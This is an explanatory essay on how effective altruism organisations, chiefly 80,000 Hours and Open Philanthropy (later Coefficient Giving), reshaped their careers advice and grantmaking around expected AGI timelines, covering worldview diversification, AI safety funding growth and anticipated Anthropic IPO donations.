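Many people's first worry was that effective altruism would lose its main way of attracting new people. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59 percent of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, more than named anything else. Rocky, a commenter on 80,000 Hours' forum post, found the new direction valuable, even exciting, but was "deeply saddened" to lose the old organisation. Rocky wanted the AGI work to have its own name and at least a small version of the broad career service to continue under the old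 one. A new organisation would struggle to match the refinement, search rankings and trust that 80,000 Hours had built up over thirteen years.

A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website for AI and might still create one. A separate site would not have settled what to do with the existing one, which failed to convey how urgent the staff thought the situation was. Bowerman told another critic that the organisation's purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into the movement. The critic answered that it did bring people into the movement, whatever its purpose.

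Koehler was more open about the downside, and guessed that 80,000 Hours would now contribute at least slightly less to effective altruism's growth. Koehler had already abandoned an update to the site's article on building the movement. But the site would still teach the movement's habits of thought, partly because people might otherwise take any job with "AI safety" in its title without asking whether the job helped. The web team wanted readers to understand the potential of transformative AI, think in terms of impact, and change careers, but was struggling to decide which should come first.

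Others worried about the causes 80,000 Hours was leaving. Rocky argued that if transformative AI is five years away, specialists in nuclear risk and pandemics need to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecast. 80,000 Hours agreed that this work was important and said it would still cover such problems where they overlap with AI. For the rest, it pointed to organisations such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. One commenter called these alternatives minnows by comparison, and 80,000 Hours itself had conceded that the areas it left would be more neglected. It still thought its staff would do more good by focusing on AI, but even if that was correct, a student interested in malaria could be worse off.

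Some people also complained about how 80,000 Hours had made the decision. One forum member, who had not yet started university, said its coaching had helped move them from clinical medicine towards biosecurity, and objected that the change had come without warning or consultation. They argued that notice would have given other career services time to expand and let student groups replace material they relied on. Some who replied doubted that a few months' notice would have helped much. One preferred the announcement's "blatant honesty" because they thought the movement's most influential people had favoured AI for years. The staff member who answered Rocky said that publishing the strategy would help other groups assess it and coordinate, but publication gave those groups no say in the decision.

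A broader criticism was that 80,000 Hours had declared the search for the best cause over. Koehler denied this, saying that the organisation had always needed a more immediate goal as a proxy for doing good. That goal had been career changes in general and was now careers that help AGI go well. Bowerman had recently spent weeks comparing problems within this area, including coups carried out with AI and the welfare of digital minds. 80,000 Hours was therefore still setting priorities, though among a narrower set of problems.

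### Two other responses to fast AI progress

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) took a different course in the same month. *Stewardship*, published on 28 March 2025 by its chief executive and chief of staff (Robinson and Howie, 2025), committed CEA to a "principles-first" approach, promoting the movement's way of choosing causes rather than any one cause. In 2025 and 2026, CEA would try to grow the movement, improve the movement's reputation and find more donors. It also promised to take more responsibility for leading the community, but said this did not mean that it owned the community.

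CEA reported that engagement with its programmes grew by 20 to 25 percent in 2025, after two years of moderate decline. This suggests that 80,000 Hours' change of focus did not immediately cause a sharp drop in new people joining the movement. But the figures cover only CEA's own programmes, and some participants may have discovered effective altruism years before. In *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), CEA set a lower growth target of 10 to 15 percent for 2026 because it wanted to prepare for much faster growth from 2027.

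That plan looks better the longer AGI takes to arrive. In the May 2026 interview, Todd recalled that ten years earlier, when AI's future was very uncertain, he chose to build effective altruism because a community of altruists can switch causes when the evidence changes. As timelines shortened, he came to think the case for working directly on AI was getting stronger. A recruit who joins in 2027 and needs a few years to become useful might not be ready in time if AGI arrives in 2030.

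MacAskill proposed a strategy between these two. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025), he argued that the movement should work on the whole transition to a world with AGI, rather than fade away as AI safety became a separate field or retreat to its original causes. He proposed adding problems such as AI-enabled coups, the character and welfare of AI systems, AI-driven persuasion, and the governance of space, while keeping global health, factory farming, biosecurity and AI safety.

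He suggested some rough proportions:

| Activity | Suggested share |
|---|---|
| Teaching material on the newer causes | 30 percent or more |
| Online debate about the transition to AGI | about 50 percent |
| People working mainly on the newer causes | about 15 percent at first, later 30 percent or more |

His main reason was that these problems were large and had far fewer people working on them than technical AI safety, which by then offered high salaries and several training programmes. He also thought some of them suited students better. A typical member of a university group is about 20 and needs around three years to start contributing to AI safety, which meant 2028 at the earliest. That would be too late if AGI came very soon, whereas many of the other problems would still need work after it arrived. He recognised a strong counterargument: AI safety groups were benefiting from a boom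 in student interest that they would miss if effective altruism groups replaced them.

MacAskill wrote that longtermism was "not all that cruxy" for this agenda, provided people had ordinary concern for future generations. That is easy to accept for coups or mass persuasion, which would harm people alive now, but less obvious for the government of space, where most of the benefits would go to people not yet born. MacAskill had defended longtermist language in 2022, the same year Zabel recommended a retreat from effective altruism and longtermism. He now thought that retreat had gone too far, though he was not asking the movement to lead with longtermist language again.

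MacAskill was also sceptical of CEA's aims of growing the movement and improving its reputation. Because growth takes years to bring results and AGI might be close, he put more value on improving how the movement thinks. He believed that the concern with reputation after FTX had failed, mainly because it left the movement's online debate lifeless. A commenter called Nick objected that this judged effective altruism too much by its ideas, when GiveWell had raised $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy and campaigns against factory farming were making progress. MacAskill replied that movements tend to get stuck on old priorities, and that doing a lot of good is not the same as doing the most good.

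### The bet on timelines in late 2026

AI has improved quickly since 80,000 Hours made its decision. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put public models at up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. Taken at face value, these figures mean the time horizon doubled about every four months for 20 months. METR estimates that it is now doubling slightly faster, every 3.6 months.

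METR changed its tasks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The tasks also mostly involve software and have checkable answers, whereas AGI would have to handle nearly every kind of intellectual work. But writing software is the skill most relevant to automating AI research, which Todd expects to speed up everything else. In the May interview he said he had been shocked that some of the best forecasters he knew gave a 10 percent chance of AI research being automated in 2026. He also cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who put the chance at 60 percent by the end of 2028.

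The forecasts 80,000 Hours has published in 2026 are more cautious than its urgency might suggest. In an October update to the companion article, Todd still saw a serious case for AGI by 2030 but put the probability above 50 percent only by 2035. Earlier in the year he had told Michaelson, who writes the newsletter *Both/And*, that there was at least a one-in-three chance of far more powerful AI within two to five years. The May strategy statement describes AI that can do most economically valuable thinking only as "likely by 2040", and a footnote explains that the date is deliberately conservative to keep the page from becoming outdated.

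Todd's advice on how much to plan for early AGI depends on career stage. An experienced official might help ten or a hundred times as much as a new graduate. Suppose a student can do 1 unit of good by starting AI work now, or 10 units by first spending a decade in government, but nothing if AGI arrives before the decade is over. Waiting is better if there is more than a 10 percent chance that AGI takes longer than a decade. If work done before an early AGI is worth five times as much, because so few people are prepared for it, the threshold rises to about 36 percent. People who are already established have less to gain by waiting, so Todd thinks they can focus more on early AGI.

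80,000 Hours has acted as though time is short. It had 50 staff by early 2026, hired about 20 more in the first half of the year, and by autumn was nearly twice the size it had been in mid-2025. In its May strategy statement, it described risks from advanced AI as the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin".

80,000 Hours has not specified what would make it return to a broader approach. After the 2025 announcement, a forum commenter asked it to commit to doing so if investment in AI fell below a stated sum or models missed a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said it would identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, and that it would set a fairly high bar for changing course. In its 2026 statement, it said its priorities would change if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem, but it gave no sum, benchmark or date.

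## How Open Philanthropy divided its money between worldviews, 2016–2026

Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, has for a decade funded malaria nets, campaigns against cages for hens and AI safety research at the same time, under a policy it calls worldview diversification. It continued to do so after 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 that it could no longer divide its own attention between causes.

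Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later became its chief executive, defined a worldview in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. These beliefs can be moral (such as whether a chicken's suffering matters), factual, or about method (such as whether to trust a calculation built on guesses).

### Why a single measure picks one winner

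The obvious way to run a foundation like this is to choose one measure, such as years of human life improved per dollar, and fund whatever scores best. In 2018, Open Philanthropy used chickens to explain why it did not want to. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that a chicken counts 1 percent as much as a human, and a 50 percent chance that it counts for nothing. Its expected weight is

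0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5%

If helping 200 chickens is worth as much as helping one human, then helping 300,000 chickens (equivalent to 1,500 humans) is better than helping 1,000 humans, but helping 100,000 chickens (equivalent to 500 humans) is not.

The apparent compromise of 0.5 percent barely restrains where the money goes, because helping chickens is so cheap. In the same post's hypothetical figures, a dollar spent getting hens out of cages improves 1,000 chicken-years of life, while GiveWell's top charities need $500 to improve one human year by the same amount. At a weight of 0.5 percent, the dollar for hens is worth 5 human years, 2,500 times the 0.002 from a dollar for GiveWell's charities. Anyone who accepted the measure would give those charities nothing until the hen campaigns ran out of good uses for money.

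The result also depends on the unit. The calculation above measures value in human lives and counts a chicken's life as worth either 1 percent of a human's or nothing. If the unit is a chicken's life instead, a human life is worth either 100 chickens' lives or, to someone who gives chickens no weight, an astronomically large number of them. The average is then astronomical too, so the calculation favors helping humans, even though it starts from the same uncertainty about how much chickens matter. Open Philanthropy found the first calculation more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing it.

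The value of protecting the far future would far outweigh that of helping hens or distributing malaria nets. On Greaves and MacAskill's larger estimate of the future population, someone who gave their argument only a 1 percent chance of being right would still value preventing extinction tens of millions of times more than the best near-termist charity. Karnofsky observed that people who reason this way seem to leave themselves no realistic chance of changing their minds.

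### How the buckets work

Open Philanthropy planned to divide its capital into separate "buckets" before comparing any grants, and to spend each bucket by the standard of a single worldview. The main candidates were a "long-termist" bucket for improving civilisation's long-run prospects, a near-termist bucket that counted only humans, and a near-termist bucket that also gave weight to animals. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose foundation is Good Ventures, make the final decision on how much each bucket gets. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, a plain-language version of the plan, compares the buckets to people with different values.

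Each bucket needs its own bar, the minimum good per dollar that a grant must be expected to do. If a grant falls short, the money stays in the bucket for later. In the chicken example, a single bar high enough to be selective about hen campaigns would rule out every malaria net, while one low enough to fund nets would let through almost any hen campaign. Separate bars allow nets to be compared with other ways of helping people, and hen campaigns with other work for animals.

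Dividing money into buckets still allows trades between worldviews. The 2018 post gives the hypothetical example of a rare-disease treatment that would improve 2 million human years for $1 million, or 2 years per dollar. That is 1,000 times better than GiveWell's usual charities, but on the common measure it scores lower than helping hens, which scores 5. Open Philanthropy thought it should fund the treatment anyway, giving up an ordinary amount of good by one worldview's standard for an extraordinary amount by another's.

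### The objection to splitting the money

The main objection to dividing the budget is that the split does not do the most good by anyone's standard. Someone who cares about animals would move the malaria money to hens, and a committed longtermist would move the money for both to preventing extinction. Investors diversify because a bad bet can ruin them, but a foundation can put everything on its best guess because backing the wrong cause will not bankrupt it.

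In *Worldview Diversification*, the current statement of the policy, Coefficient Giving concedes that the policy "will fail to maximize impact by any single standard". It defends the policy on the grounds that there may be no neutral way to decide which standard is right. It calls this position controversial in philosophy and does not claim that it is obviously correct.

Karnofsky also argued that dividing the money could do more good even if worldviews can be compared, because the best projects in each cause get funded first. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others, and that giving a cause ten times as much money does only twice as much good. Spreading the money evenly produces 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while putting it all into the best worldview produces 2 × 5 = 10.

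This reply works only when the worldviews are fairly close in value. If the best one is k times as good as each of the other nine, spreading the money produces k + 9 and concentrating it produces 2k, so concentrating is better once k is more than 9. For the hens, k was 2,500. Karnofsky acknowledged that differences of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. The reply therefore fails in the same cases that made a common measure so unattractive.

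He also argued from fairness. People with different values who did not yet know which of them would become rich might agree that whoever did would fund some of the others' causes. Under the same assumption about returns, the rich person would do half as much good by their own standard, but everyone else would be far better off than if their causes had got nothing.

These arguments are more persuasive about values than about facts. There may be no neutral answer to how much a hen matters, but when AGI will arrive is a factual question, and people can revise their forecasts as evidence comes in. Open Philanthropy also said in 2018 that more money should go to worldviews with unusually good opportunities. So someone who accepted the whole scheme could still increase the AI budget because they expected AGI sooner.

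### The longtermist share

Open Philanthropy has given three figures for the longtermist share, and they measure different things:

| Date | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | at least 50 percent | probable recommendation for all available capital |
| End of 2022 | about 30 percent | funding allocated up to then |
| January 2023 | 30–50 percent | cautious assumption for planning budgets |

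The 30 percent is consistent with Open Philanthropy still following its plan. The 2018 figure covered all its capital, most of it still unspent, and the organization thought its giving might not peak for ten years or more. Its spending on catastrophic risks also grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022.

In 2021, Open Philanthropy divided its management along the same line. Karnofsky kept the longtermist grants, and Alexander Berger became co-chief executive in charge of most of the rest. The organisation kept the label "longtermist" but changed the name of Berger's side from "near-termist" to "Global Health and Wellbeing". Karnofsky explained in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that "near-termist" wrongly suggested a lack of concern for future generations. He expected Berger's grants to show recognisable results within about ten years, whereas some key premises of the longtermist work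 might not become clear for decades.

Open Philanthropy kept the longtermist label for two more years, until 2023, when it renamed the whole portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks", reasoning that AI and biological risks were not only long-term issues. Zabel's team changed its name around the same time.

### The pause after FTX and the new bar

When the FTX exchange collapsed in November 2022, many of the Future Fund's grantees needed a new funder. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but a fall in Meta's shares had shrunk its resources. It paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community, while keeping its existing promises and continuing to make some urgent grants.

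The pause ended around December. In January 2023, Open Philanthropy described how it had chosen a stricter bar. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some made by funders linked to FTX. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They then sorted the list into tiers and worked out what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier.

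To set a budget, they estimated how much they could spend each year if the longtermist capital had to last 20 to 50 years. With a 5 percent return after inflation, the capital would last about 20 years if they spent 8 percent of the original sum each year, and about 50 years if they spent 5.5 percent. They decided to fund the top four tiers, and the fifth in some circumstances, such as when a grant would take little time to investigate.

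About 40 percent of the previous 18 months' longtermist spending would have reached the top four tiers, and about 70 percent the top five. Open Philanthropy's best guess was that 55 percent would have passed the bar, though it called the exercise "very messy". It did not consider the rest bad grants. It expected total longtermist spending to hold steady or grow, because many good projects had lost their other funding. One forum commenter asked why the money should last 20 to 50 years when many people's AGI timelines had become much shorter.

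### The decision to expand

Karnofsky stepped down as co-chief executive in 2023 to work on AI risk, and Berger became sole chief executive. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) explained how Open Philanthropy had reconsidered the split between its two portfolios.

Open Philanthropy had expected FTX's Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. When FTX collapsed, the amount Open Philanthropy expected to be spent on catastrophic risks fell by more than half. Its rule of thumb was that halving the money in a field doubles the good that the next dollar does, so further spending on these risks looked more valuable, even though the scandal had damaged longtermism's reputation.

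Open Philanthropy's own losses were another reason to spend less on global health. Its assets fell by about half in 2022 and had since regained half of the loss. Having less money raises the bar for funding, which affects global health most because many global health grants clear the bar only narrowly. Rapid advances in AI had also led Berger to expect more transformative effects from it.

Open Philanthropy kept the stricter bar and aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find enough good grants. It cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year, the same as in 2020. Berger expected to revisit the split before the end of 2026.

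In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) reported that Open Philanthropy had spent roughly $50 million on technical AI safety research in 2024, and called that rate "too slow". Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire senior people and had been disappointed by earlier research grants. It had also taken too long to notice that better AI models were making safety research more productive. Berger left open whether Good Ventures should spend much faster now that AI timelines seemed to have shortened. He published this in March 2025, the same month that 80,000 Hours announced its change of strategy.

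### AI spending since 2024

The increase came under the new name, Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives comparable totals for three years:

| Year | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | over $150 million by September |

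AI's share of Coefficient's giving grew in 2025, as AI grants more than doubled while total giving rose by a little over half. In 2026 Coefficient approved its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also shortened its investigations. For example, it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million towards an institute that would draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

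Coefficient justified this speed by arguing that transformative AI might arrive within a few years and that the field should be ready for new donors, who might soon appear. It did not appeal to the value of future generations.

Berger was slow to accept shorter timelines. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, published in March 2026, he wrote that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He had spent most of his time at the organization on global health and had at first doubted that AI work was as important as his colleagues believed. For several years running he had half expected AI progress to slow down, and it had not. He now thought continued fast progress looked like the default, though he noted that extrapolating trends this way can also feed bubbles. He warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, but six months later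 it was on course to nearly triple.

Claire Zabel, who wrote the 2022 memo on leaving out longtermism, leads a team she launched in 2025 to work out what Coefficient should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Coefficient's other AI teams fund work suited to both shorter and longer timelines, so the organization diversifies within AI as well as between causes.

### Do the buckets still hold?

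Coefficient now lists four worldviews: Global Health and Wellbeing, Global Catastrophic Risk, Scientific and Technological Progress, and Animal-Inclusive. None has longtermism in its name, but the description of the catastrophic risk worldview still includes the longtermist concern about events that could "permanently curtail humanity's potential".

AI spending has grown without shrinking the other budgets. In July 2026, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. The larger sum is "a one-off surge" for 2026 alone, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), though the money may take longer to reach charities. GiveWell expected its grants from all donors to total around $1 billion that year, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*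 (2026).

Coefficient was also increasing its giving to farm animal welfare, and the largest grant in its history went to malaria nets. Coefficient Giving (2026) announced in August that it and GiveWell would spend $276 million on nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, $212 million of it from Coefficient.

One reason was that there was more money to spend. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that Good Ventures' assets had grown roughly 50 percent since the end of 2023. By July it also expected a lot of new money from other donors, and it halved its cost-effectiveness bar for global health, from one healthy year of life per $50 to one per $100.

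AI was a secondary reason to spend global health money sooner. If transformative AI arrives safely, it could make the world so much richer that far fewer people need health aid, so money set aside for that aid does more good if spent now. The prospect of AGI has therefore sped up spending on malaria as well as on AI safety.

Eric Dalva argued on the EA Forum that the $1 billion was a mistake, because over ten years donations to AI, biosecurity and several other causes would probably do much more good than donations to global health. This is the old complaint about failing to do the most good by a single standard. Another user replied that Coefficient had far more than $1 billion to give away, so other causes might not lose anything.

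Keeping a separate bucket of money for each worldview is easy to defend when budgets are growing. Berger wrote in March that some choices between worldviews were still "zero-sum", but nearly every fund had a larger budget for 2026. The policy faced a harder test in 2022 and 2023, when money was short and Open Philanthropy cut GiveWell's allocation while planning to expand its work on catastrophic risks. The buckets kept global health from losing all its funding to AI, but never guaranteed it a fixed share.

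### The money expected from Anthropic

Much of the new money would come from the AI industry. Berger expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share.

Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, set out what the company, its staff and its founders had promised. At the offer price, the promises come to about:

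| Source | Value |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion |
| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion |
| Anthropic's matching shares | $46 billion |
| The seven founders' pledges of 80 percent of their shares | $112 billion |

The founders' pledges are the largest item and the least certain. Anthropic describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided who will get the money or when. They may have to wait up to a year to sell, and most other shareholders up to 180 days. The values also change with the share price, which fell from $97.17 at the close of the first day of trading to $87.64 two trading days later. At the lower price, the founders' pledges were worth about $118 billion.

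Nobody knows how much of any charitable windfall from Anthropic's IPO will go to causes that effective altruists favour. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities for the global poor and for wild animals are preparing for donations. But the US Treasury secretary has said that at least one Anthropic founder will give to a government savings programme for American children, and the company has already promised $50 million for charities around San Francisco.

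These donors could weaken Coefficient's control over the balance between causes. The buckets divided one couple's fortune, but other donors have their own preferences, and Berger had already written in 2025 that their money was not interchangeable between causes. If Anthropic's staff give mostly to AI safety, the reasoning that favoured AI after FTX would instead favour other causes. Twice the money in the field would halve the good done by the next dollar, so Coefficient would have reason to put more of its own money into health or animals.

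The donations also raise a conflict of interest, because organisations that scrutinise AI companies would depend on those companies' share prices. Moskovitz and Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Coefficient has since gone further by committing any shares from its own AI and biosecurity investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep its AI policy work independent (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026).

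That does not protect grantees from a crash. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years, and suspected that Moskovitz was heavily exposed. One person Chen consulted thought the chance was "not that low". Another suggested that the loss might matter less than it seems, because AI safety funding would be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled. That reasoning does not apply to global health, because a crash would take away the expected donations and leave just as many children at risk of malaria.
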